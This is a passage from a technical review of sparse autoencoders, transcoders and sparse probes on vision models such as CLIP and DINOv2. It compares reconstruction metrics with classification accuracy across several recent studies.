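where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average similarity over all classes. A loss of 6.762 would mean that the right class leads the average by about 0.146, which is reasonable for CLIP. Leaving out the factor also compresses the differences between a good and a bad reconstruction. Even so, it's surprising that a reconstruction missing up to 32% of the variance would leave the loss unchanged to three decimals. The reconstructions might not have reached CLIP's output in this evaluation, and accuracies would be needed to support the claim of full recovery.

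### How many active features a vision SAE needs

Accuracy after substitution also depends on how many features the SAE may use, and vision SAEs tend to use many. Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs on ViT-B/32 used more than 500 features per patch to reach levels of explained variance that SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 reached with 12 to 74 per token. One SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, had 122,631 active features on the class token, but people had used it successfully to steer the generator.

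They offer several explanations. Pictures may contain more information per token than text, and training methods borrowed from language models may not suit vision. The class token behaves differently from patches because it has to summarise the whole picture in later layers. ViT-B/32 divides a picture into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 processes up to 1,024, so each image token may have to hold more information.

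Some evidence supports the patch-size explanation. A patch in ViT-B/16 covers a quarter of the area of one in ViT-B/32, and PatchSAE needed only 149 active features on ViT-B/16, although its training settings differed. In the experiments on several layers described below, ViT-B/16 was also easier to reconstruct than ViT-B/32 with the same number of active features.

Zaigrajew and colleagues (2025) avoided having to choose a single level of sparsity. Their Matryoshka SAE for CLIP, named after the nested Russian dolls, learns to reconstruct the embedding with several numbers of features at once. If $\hat{x}_k$ is the reconstruction from the k largest features, the training loss is a weighted sum:

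$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \,\|x - \hat{x}_k\|^2$$

The strongest features then have to give a usable rough reconstruction by themselves, and the weaker ones refine it. When the reconstruction is substituted into the model, accuracy can therefore be plotted against L0 with a single SAE, whereas other methods need a new SAE for each point.

### Replacing a step in every layer

An SAE on one layer leaves all other layers intact. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the small network that processes each token separately, in up to all 12 layers of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. They left the attention steps unchanged.

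The sparse features came from transcoders. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few sparse features, so it can replace the MLP. For example, if an MLP turns evidence of fur and water into evidence of an otter, a transcoder feature might activate when fur and water occur together and add evidence of an otter to the output.

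In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of each layer also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If $z_i$ is the sparse code that the transcoder computes from the MLP input at layer i, the predicted output at layer j is

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} D_{i \to j}\, z_i$$

where $D_{i \to j}$ is the decoder from layer i to layer j. Twelve layers need 78 such decoders. Each layer has 12,288 features, and in the main version at most 128 are active per token. An ordinary transcoder has only the decoders from a layer to itself.

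Replacing several layers is harder than replacing them one at a time. During training, each transcoder receives activations from the intact model. In what Chatzoudis and colleagues call cascaded replacement, the output of one transcoder changes the input of the next:

$$x'_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell+1} = (x'_\ell - x_\ell) + (\hat{y}'_\ell - y_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ come from the intact model, and $x'_\ell$ and $\hat{y}'_\ell$ from the modified one. The equation omits the attention steps, which pass errors on to other tokens. The difference from the intact model carries over to the next layer, where the transcoder adds its own error and also receives an input unlike those in its training data.

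The table shows zero-shot accuracy (%) after Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers for the class token only, the patch tokens only, or all tokens. The first row shows PatchSAE for comparison, although it replaced the whole residual stream at one layer. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and COCO contains images of everyday scenes.

| Dataset and model | L0 | Original | Class token | Patch tokens | All tokens | All tokens, raw ratio |
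|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (PatchSAE) | 149 | 68.25 | – | – | 64.82 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | up to 128 per layer | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | up to 128 per layer | 65.97 | 65.92 | 58.57 | 58.82 | 89.2% |
| COCO, ViT-B/32 | up to 128 per layer | 43.12 | 43.36 | 38.94 | 39.12 | 90.7% |
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | up to 128 per layer | 43.56 | 43.62 | 42.00 | 42.08 | 96.6% |
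| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/32 | up to 128 per layer | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.74 | 68.90 | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 | up to 128 per layer | 84.34 | 84.02 | 81.40 | 80.94 | 96.0% |

Replacing the class token's MLPs barely lowers accuracy, while replacing the patches' MLPs lowers it by up to 12 points. Replacing both makes little further difference. ViT-B/16 loses less accuracy than ViT-B/32 on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, full replacement lowers accuracy by 7 to 11 points. Chen and colleagues reported a two-point gap on the same dataset with a trained probe, but the two experiments are too different to compare directly. This one measures how much accuracy drops when the original classifier must use sparse features without adapting to them.

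The scores may still be somewhat too high. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained separate transcoders for each dataset, so the features suited the test pictures. They also say the test splits are the same ones they used to train the transcoders, so the transcoders may have been trained on the test pictures.

### Why the class token is so robust

Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the class token tolerates replacement because many earlier layers contribute to its reconstruction, so an error in any one of them matters less. Patch tokens depend mainly on features from the same layer. They measured each layer's contribution by projecting it onto the full reconstruction.

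Another, simpler explanation for the near-perfect recovery is that the MLP output for the class token may not matter much for accuracy. When only the class token runs on transcoders, all the patch tokens still go through their original MLPs, and the class token keeps collecting information from them through attention. Deleting the class token's MLP output in all 12 layers, or replacing it with an average, would test this. If accuracy stayed close to the original, the near-perfect recovery would be weak evidence of the transcoders' quality.

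An experiment on the last layer gives part of the answer. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only that layer's MLP in ViT-B/32 and then removed the contribution of the source layer with the highest score for each picture. They also tried keeping only the four highest-scoring layers. These are the accuracies for the class token:

| Dataset | Original | Full transcoder | Top layer removed | Only top four kept |
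|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.31 | 59.91 | 60.72 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.26 | 42.78 | 43.00 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.54 | 74.86 | 80.48 |

On ImageNet-100, removing the top contribution lowers the score by almost six points, so the last MLP's output matters there and the transcoder reproduces something useful. On COCO, the reconstruction scores within 0.4 points of the original model even without the top contribution. The full transcoder's score of 43.26 on COCO is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the task hardly depends on the MLP it replaces. Chatzoudis and colleagues claim that keeping four layers recovers the original accuracy, which holds for COCO and ImageNet-100 but less well for CIFAR-100.

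Accuracy also depends on how early the replacement starts. With all tokens included, replacing layers 7 to 11 of ViT-B/32 gives 62.08% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the original 61.65%. Starting at layer 3 lowers accuracy to 54.84%, and starting at layer 0 lowers it to 51.12%. An error in an early patch token can spread to other tokens through many attention steps. No attention follows the last MLP, so an error in a patch token there can't reach the class token.

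The largest gains also come from replacing the later layers. One version of the transcoder keeps the 128 features with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. When it replaced the patch tokens in layers 7 to 11, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 61.65% to 63.18% in ViT-B/32 and from 65.97% to 67.24% in ViT-B/16. With 10,000 test pictures, gains of this size are probably not due to chance, although they are the best of many results. Lower confidence can't explain gains in accuracy. Transcoders trained on CIFAR-100's small, blurry pictures may remove variation that is irrelevant to those pictures, which supports the explanation based on the SAE's training data.

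Ordinary transcoders were more accurate than cross-layer transcoders when everything was replaced. In ViT-B/32, the ordinary ones scored 53.89% on CIFAR-100, 39.54% on COCO and 70.10% on ImageNet-100, compared with 51.12%, 39.12% and 68.90%. Chatzoudis and colleagues prefer the cross-layer version because it shows how much each earlier layer contributes to a later one.

### Why reconstruction scores do not predict accuracy

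Researchers usually judge an SAE or transcoder by R², the share of activation variance it explains. The next table compares R², averaged over layers and tokens, with accuracy after full replacement of all tokens. It includes a third version, JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. Each cell gives R², then accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and model | JumpReLU | TopK, positive features | TopK, absolute values |
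|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 0.889 / 49.40 | 0.910 / 51.12 | 0.889 / 48.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 0.937 / 62.45 | 0.937 / 58.82 | 0.920 / 56.72 |
| COCO, ViT-B/32 | 0.897 / 38.60 | 0.912 / 39.12 | 0.893 / 40.06 |
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | 0.954 / 43.00 | 0.938 / 42.08 | 0.895 / 34.16 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/32 | 0.898 / 71.60 | 0.900 / 68.90 | 0.850 / 60.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 | 0.951 / 83.12 | 0.945 / 80.94 | 0.908 / 70.78 |

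Large differences in R² usually go with large differences in accuracy, as in the last row, but small differences in R² don't reliably predict which version is more accurate. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, two versions have the same R² but differ by 3.6 points in accuracy. On COCO with ViT-B/32, the version with the lowest R² has the highest accuracy.

Comparing layers makes the mismatch between reconstruction quality and accuracy clearer. In ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, Chatzoudis and colleagues got the worst reconstructions around layers 7 to 9, where R² fell to about 0.86, yet replacing layers 7 to 11 did not reduce accuracy. The first layers had almost perfect reconstructions, but including layers 0 to 2 in the replacement lowered accuracy by another 3.7 points.

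Joseph and colleagues' results for MLP outputs in single layers of ViT-B/32 follow a similar pattern. The table adds four layers to the earlier comparison of layers 0 and 1, at the same sparsity penalty.

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892 | 57 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.817 | 250 | 1.107 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 294 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 417 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 406 | 0.072 |
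| 5 | 0.768 | 368 | 0.061 |

The SAEs for layers 1 and 2 explain the same share of the variance, but the increase in loss is more than eight times as large at layer 1. From layer 2 to layer 5, both the explained variance and the increase in loss fall.

Averaging over tokens is one reason for the mismatch. The class token is one of 50 tokens in ViT-B/32 and one of 197 in ViT-B/16, so it contributes little to an average R², even though CLIP's final embedding comes from it alone. Another reason is that researchers usually measure R² on the intact model's activations, whereas transcoders in a cascade receive inputs that earlier ones have changed.

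The direction of the error also affects accuracy. R² depends only on the error's squared length, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. This helps SpLiCE, because much of its error lies in directions along which the class descriptions don't differ. The toy SAE that dropped only the water coordinate had a tiny error, but it made the otter and the cat identical.

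### How a few very large values inflate explained variance

Explained variance can be misleading even as a measure of reconstruction. In some transformers, a few tokens have massive activations, which are many times larger than the activations of other tokens. Delisle and Tan studied their effect mostly in language models, but also in DINOv2-base, a successor to DINO (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained SAEs with an average of 32 active features on DINOv2-base's layer 8 patch tokens, using images from CIFAR-100.

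The longest patch vector there was 57 times as long as the median one. The first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) held 96.2% of the variance. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside this direction "content variance". The SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the content variance.

The two figures are consistent because the total is a weighted average. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and let FVU be the fraction of variance unexplained, or 1 − R². Then

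$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The remaining term is the error on the content, 0.343, multiplied by its weight of 0.038, which gives 0.013. The total error is therefore smaller than the error on the content by a factor of 1/0.038, or about 26.

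One patch in a hundred can produce this, as a toy example shows. Suppose that 99 patches have the value 0 along some direction and one has the value 50. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or 24.75. Suppose also that the other directions, which describe what the patches show, have a total variance of 1. The large value then accounts for 24.75 of 25.75, or 96.1%, of the variance. An SAE that reproduces it exactly and misses 34.3% of the remaining variance has a total FVU of 0.343/25.75, or 0.013, the same as in DINOv2.

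A useless SAE would also score well. If its only working feature marked the one large patch and it reconstructed the other 99 patches as the same average vector, it would explain 96.1% of the variance, but its output would contain nothing about what those 99 patches show.

The large values can't be ignored, since the model may depend on them. Delisle and Tan tested this in a language model, GPT-2, by training an SAE without the tokens that had very large activations. It reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as a standard SAE. But when it processed all tokens, it failed on those with large activations, and the model's loss with reconstructions rose to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

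A model can also perform better with reconstructions that have a higher total FVU. Delisle and Tan rescaled the activations of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B before training so that all directions had more similar variances. The total FVU became 2.4 times as large, but the content FVU fell from 0.323 to 0.196 and the model's loss fell from 2.505 to 2.465, so content FVU was the better guide to this model's performance.

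Delisle and Tan did not measure classification accuracy for DINOv2, so it is unknown how much the missing 34.3% would matter there. CLIP may have a similar problem, since Joseph and colleagues also found patch tokens with unusually large activations in ViT-B/32. In language models, early MLPs write the massive activations. If the layer 1 MLP does the same in CLIP, that could help explain why deleting its output is so harmful, and why an SAE with ordinary explained variance does so much damage there. This is a guess until someone measures the dominant direction at that layer.

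Delisle and Tan tried two remedies in DINOv2. They first removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This lowered the content FVU only slightly, from 0.343 to 0.333, whereas the same step had reduced it by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used models with registers, which are extra tokens where a vision transformer can store large values outside the patches. In a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers, the dominant direction held just 4% of the patch variance, and the total and content FVU were almost the same, at 0.428 and 0.441. The total FVU was 33 times as high as in the model without registers, while the content FVU was only 28% higher.

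## How accurate is a new classifier built on sparse features?

The LLaVA score of 0.83 came from a trained probe rather than from substitution. The fair baseline for such a probe is a linear classifier trained on the same layer's dense activations, with the same images and the same amount of tuning. On CLIP and DINOv2, the sparse and dense classifiers have scored within three points of each other on the datasets they were trained for, and either one can score higher.

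### Classifiers on named CLIP features

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a concept bottleneck model from SAE features. Such a model first scores a picture on named concepts, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those concept scores. Earlier researchers usually chose the concepts first, often by asking a language model which ones matter for each class, and then trained a model to detect them. However, CLIP may be unable to detect a concept chosen that way.

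Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures. They named each feature after the word whose CLIP text embedding was closest to the feature's decoder direction, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. They then trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets, with a penalty on the weights so that each class would depend on few features. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two versions of CLIP.

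| Image encoder and classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 59.6 | 38.7 | 75.6 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-50, dense probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50, sparse probe | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68.6 | 41.2 | 91.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-B/16, dense probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| ViT-B/16, sparse probe | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

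The dense scores on ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets come from other papers, where the classifiers may have been trained differently. Rao and colleagues appear to have trained the dense probe themselves only on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, and the gap disappears there.

For CIFAR-100, this comparison is cleaner than the LLaVA one because both classifiers start from the same CLIP vector. The one-point gap with ViT-B/16 gives a raw recovery ratio of 98.8%, close to LLaVA-Gemma's 97.6%. But if Rao and colleagues had divided by CLIP's zero-shot score, the ratio for the same features would have been 120%, so LLaVA-Gemma's undocumented baseline could greatly affect its ratio.

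Named features also let people edit the new classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one, using only five concepts per class, on a version of Waterbirds in which every land bird in the training set appeared on land and every water bird on water. Its accuracy was 82.8% on test pictures without that link. When the researchers kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy rose to 89.4%, and accuracy on water birds pictured on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. The edit shows which concepts the new classifier used, but CLIP's own zero-shot classifier may weigh them quite differently.

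### Dense and sparse probes on three encoders

Olson and colleagues made the most extensive comparison on vision models, using three image encoders: DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. For each encoder, they trained ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on the final embeddings of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The researchers tested seven levels of sparsity and SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 times as many features as the embedding has dimensions.

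They then trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using the same settings for dense and sparse inputs, and tested them on five datasets. Four of these contain ImageNet classes but different images. V2 has newly collected photographs, Sketch has pencil sketches, A has photographs selected because they mislead classifiers, and R has paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Each cell shows per cent accuracy for the dense embedding, then for the features of an SAE with eightfold expansion and a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.5.

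| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23 / 83.84 | 75.00 / 75.46 | 62.18 / 63.38 | 58.19 / 61.83 | 75.15 / 66.31 |
| CLIP | 79.67 / 81.85 | 70.16 / 72.54 | 53.50 / 53.83 | 42.07 / 39.56 | 57.54 / 55.77 |
| ResNet | 80.14 / 78.28 | 68.61 / 66.38 | 28.75 / 25.37 | 5.00 / 2.61 | 27.34 / 23.21 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features generalise better to unfamiliar pictures than the original embeddings do. Their results support this on three of the four shifted datasets for DINOv2 and on two for CLIP. But averaged over all four, the sparse classifier is less accurate than the original for every encoder: 66.7% against 67.6% for DINOv2, 55.4% against 55.8% for CLIP and 29.4% against 32.4% for the ResNet. The largest change in the table is DINOv2's nine-point drop on R. An SAE trained on photographs might represent paintings and cartoons badly,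 but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same SAE slightly improved accuracy on pencil sketches.

The ResNet does worse with sparse features on every dataset. Olson and colleagues attribute this to its embedding, which is specific to ImageNet. Training a network to classify ImageNet with a linear last layer already makes its final embedding suitable for a linear classifier, so an SAE has little to improve and can still lose information.

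DINOv2's accuracy was stable over a wide range of sparsity penalties, but CLIP's fell at high sparsity. Accuracy was about the same for all three SAE types.

CLIP's gain of 2.2 points on ImageNet may come from the SAE's earlier training on the same pictures. The results of Rao and colleagues are consistent with this, since their SAE was trained on other pictures and scored 0.4 to 0.7 points below the dense probe on ImageNet. But training on ImageNet can't be enough, because when Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on it without a sparsity penalty (λ = 0), the results were similar to those of the dense embeddings. The gain seems to need sparsity as well.

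### What the activation function removes

In a supplementary experiment, Olson and colleagues trained the linear classifier on the encoder's output before the activation function sets most features to zero. This raised accuracy to a high level for SAEs with strict sparsity penalties.

Linear algebra explains why. Before the activation function, a ReLU encoder produces

$$u = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$$

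which has at least eight times as many entries as $x$. Unless $W_{enc}$ is degenerate, its columns are linearly independent, and anyone who has $u$ can recover $x$ exactly:

$$x = W_{enc}^{+}(u - b_{enc}), \qquad W_{enc}^{+} = (W_{enc}^{\top}W_{enc})^{-1}W_{enc}^{\top}$$

Every linear class score $w \cdot x$ is therefore also a linear score on $u$, and vice versa. A linear classifier on $u$ can produce exactly the same scores as one on the dense embedding, so with good training it should be equally accurate, however strict the penalty was.

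The toy SAE for fur, water, metal and sand shows that the loss happens at the ReLU. Raising its threshold from 0.6 to 1.2 gives u = (1.8, −0.2, −4.2, −2.2) for the otter, x = (3, 1), and u = (1.8, −1.0, −4.2, −1.4) for the cat, x = (3, 0.2). A linear classifier can still tell them apart by the second entry of u. After the ReLU, both become (1.8, 0, 0, 0), so no classifier can distinguish them.

When a very sparse SAE scores badly, the encoder has kept the class information, but the activation function has removed it or left it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Skipping the activation function restores the accuracy but gives up sparsity, because almost every entry of the pre-activation vector $u$ is non-zero. The classifier is then using the dense embedding in different coordinates, so the restored accuracy shouldn't count as recovery by sparse features.

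A linear classifier on $u$ can do nothing that a dense probe can't, so any real gain from sparse features in the earlier table must come from the activation function or from how the classifiers were trained. A moderate threshold can apparently help a linear classifier, while a strict one removes too much.

### Why sparse features can help a linear classifier

With a ReLU encoder, the score for class $c$ is

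$$s_c(x) = a_{c0} + \sum_i a_{ci}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The SAE encoder and the probe together form a neural network with one hidden layer. Training the SAE fixed the hidden weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ without labels, and the probe learns only the output weights $a_{ci}$. Like the later layers of a language model, this network can therefore separate classes that a linear classifier on $x$ cannot. Suppose the second coordinate is 2 (mostly water) or −2 (mostly sand) for beach scenes and 0 for indoor scenes. No threshold on that coordinate separates the two groups. With the original threshold of 0.6, either the water or the sand feature of the toy SAE is 1.4 for every beach scene, and both are 0 for indoor scenes, so their sum separates the groups.

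More dimensions help only when combined with this non-linearity. Multiplying $x$ by a taller matrix gives the classifier more inputs but no new decision boundaries, whereas each feature added after a ReLU creates another point where the slope of a class score can change. For DINOv2, the embedding has 1,536 numbers and the SAE has 12,288 features, so a 1,000-class classifier grows from 1.5 million weights to 12.3 million. A dense probe with its own hidden layer would be a fairer comparison for the larger classifier than a linear probe.

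Identical training settings can also favour one input over the other. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one step on a picture changes the class score for that picture by

$$\Delta s_c = -\eta\,(p_c - y_c)\,\|z\|^2$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. If the feature vector is longer than the dense embedding, the same learning rate trains the sparse classifier faster, and after a fixed number of steps the dense one may still be improving. A penalty on the weights has a similar side effect, because inputs with small values need large weights. The dense scores of Olson and colleagues, which they did not tune extensively, may therefore be somewhat low.

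Finally, sparse features might reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. If a single feature is active for whales and almost nothing else, a few examples are enough to find it, while a dense classifier has to estimate a weight for each of 1,536 numbers. Olson and colleagues found some features like this in DINOv2. For each feature, they found the smallest category in WordNet (a hierarchy of English nouns) that contains all the classes that activate it, then measured what share of that category's ImageNet classes activate the feature. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features covered more than 99% of their category, compared with none of the encoder's 61,440 original dimensions. In layer 36, 90 features completely covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The 479 features are only about 0.1% of the total, so most classes probably need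 combinations of features that match them less closely.

### What happened when researchers tuned the dense baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea about labels on language models. They collected 113 two-class text datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B with the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Both kinds of probe read only the last token of each text.

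Five methods were tried for the dense baseline: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each had ten candidate settings, compared on validation data. Each sparse probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. All probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

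They then asked whether a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score does better on new data when SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

Sparse features might have been more useful under harder conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried several:

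| Condition | What they varied | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | Other languages, altered names, harder versions of a task | Often worse than logistic regression |

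When labels were wrong or inputs had changed, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets but did not improve average performance on new examples.

The results on changed inputs are relevant to the claim about unfamiliar pictures. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" and tested on sentences in another language. The eight features that differed most between classes included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight by relevance, and the probe's AUC on the changed sentences was 0.024 higher with the top feature alone than with all eight. Here, the probe had probably used the extra features to fit accidental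 patterns in the training set.

Their method also guards against the inflated score that comes from testing many SAEs and reporting the best result. Suppose a researcher trains 63 sparse classifiers, one for every combination of SAE type, size and sparsity in the vision experiments of Olson and colleagues, and all 63 have a true accuracy of 82%. On 50,000 test pictures, each measured score has a standard error of 0.17 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 63 would score about 0.4 points too high on average. The real bias would be smaller because the classifiers share the same test pictures. If Olson and colleagues chose their setting by its test score, this bias might explain part of DINOv2's gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet. CLIP's gain of 2.2 points is too large for this bias to explain, and an undertuned dense classifier is the more likely problem.

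The text results may not apply to images. The vision SAEs were trained on ImageNet images, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs had no special exposure to the 113 datasets. Two-class tasks also leave less room for a hidden layer to help than 1,000-class tasks do. But nobody has yet published a comparable vision test with tuned non-linear baselines and a separate validation set, so the reported gains of sparse over dense probes remain provisional. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple baselines could match SAE probes when both used many tokens, so the lack of a dense average in the LLaVA experiment matters more.

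### Training CLIP to be sparse from the start

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained new CLIP models with sparse embeddings from the beginning. They dispute the common view that a model has to lose accuracy to become interpretable.

The method adds a ReLU after CLIP's last projection, so the embedding has no negative entries, and makes that projection 72 times as wide, with 55,296 outputs instead of 768. With these two changes, CLIP's ordinary contrastive training leaves most entries at zero, without a decoder or reconstruction loss.

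In small trial runs, adding the ReLU lowered accuracy unless the embedding was also widened, and widening the embedding without the ReLU didn't help. Stronger ways to enforce sparsity, such as TopK or a penalty, did clearly worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that these methods make the embedding too sparse early in training, before the model has learned much.

The main experiment compared two sparse ViT-L/14 models with a dense one, all trained on 2.2 billion image–text pairs. All scores are zero-shot percentages. The retrieval rows give the share of COCO searches in which the first result was correct.

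| | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of embedding entries active | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.1 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 75.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| Average of these six | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
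| Average of six fine-grained datasets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the picture for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for a picture | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse model has a slightly higher average, but its advantage on the first six datasets depends on ImageNet-A. Without it, the dense model leads 76.6% to 76.4%. On ImageNet itself, the sparse model scores about a point lower. Retrieval performance drops more, and the drop is larger in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues think their sparse models focus on a picture's main subject, while a COCO caption usually mentions several things.

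These results are good evidence that a sparse CLIP can classify about as well as a dense one, but weaker evidence that interpretability comes without drawbacks, since the embedding is far wider and some tasks get worse. The gain in interpretability also depends on how it is measured. Qin and colleagues used the average similarity between pictures that activate the same feature, measured with the original CLIP. On ImageNet, it was 0.549 for the sparse model and 0.559 for the sparser one, compared with 0.519 for a public SAE and 0.485 for pictures in general.

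That public SAE comes from *Prisma*, and its reconstructions replace the last-layer class token in a smaller model, ViT-B/32. Qin and colleagues report that this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. They attribute the baseline to OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32 reaches only 63.2%, so the model was probably the version trained on DataComp. The 67.5% measures how well an existing model performs with the SAE's reconstructions, whereas Sparse CLIP's 77.1% is the score of a new model with its own weights. The new model may have learned different features and may make different mistakes, so its score is no evidence of how faithfully any description captures the dense CLIP.

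### Using features to restrain fine-tuning

Retraining can change a model so much that the old features no longer describe it. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), using an SAE trained on the original CLIP ViT-B/16. On the original embeddings, the SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained. After standard fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet, the SAE's error was 128% of the variance, worse than always outputting the average embedding. Only 19% of the active features were the same as before.

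To limit this drift, Morelli and colleagues added the SAE to the fine-tuning loss. Let Δr be the change in a picture's embedding since the start of fine-tuning and Δz the change in its features. Their method minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\,\|\Delta r - W_{dec}\,\Delta z\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,z_i^{\text{old}} = 0} |z_i^{\text{new}}|$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises changes that the SAE's directions can't represent, and the third penalises activating features that were inactive before fine-tuning. The model can still strengthen or weaken the features it already used. For example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner, and fine-tuning made the pirate-ship feature stronger than the schooner feature.

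The table compares this with standard fine-tuning and with a simpler penalty, $\lambda\|\Delta r\|^2$, which needs no SAE. The shifted column averages results on ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R. For CIFAR-100, the researchers paired the encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet with CLIP's text classifier, without further training.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted datasets | CIFAR-100 | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
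| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 63.6% | 19% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 70.4% | 67% |
| SAE penalty | 82.9% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 78% |

Restraining the change helps a great deal, but the SAE adds little accuracy beyond the simple penalty. The differences of 0.1 points are no larger than the variation between training runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the gains marginal. The SAE penalty had a clearer lead on wildlife camera pictures from new locations, with a macro F1 of 38.1 against 34.7, although that score varied by 1.6 points between runs. Its performance also depended on the SAE. With 32 active features instead of 16, and no new search for penalty strengths, the average on shifted datasets fell from 64.6% to 60.7%.

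The fine-tuned model no longer uses the SAE when it classifies a picture, so the 82.9% is the accuracy of a dense classifier and can't be used as a recovery score for sparse features.

### Training the autoencoder with class labels

An SAE can also learn from labels while the vision model stays frozen. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet together with a table M that records which of the 16,384 features belong to which of the 1,000 classes. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the embedding and for activating features that belong to the picture's class. A picture's score for class $c$ is roughly the share of its active features that belong to that class:

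$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ \text{active}} M_{ic}$$

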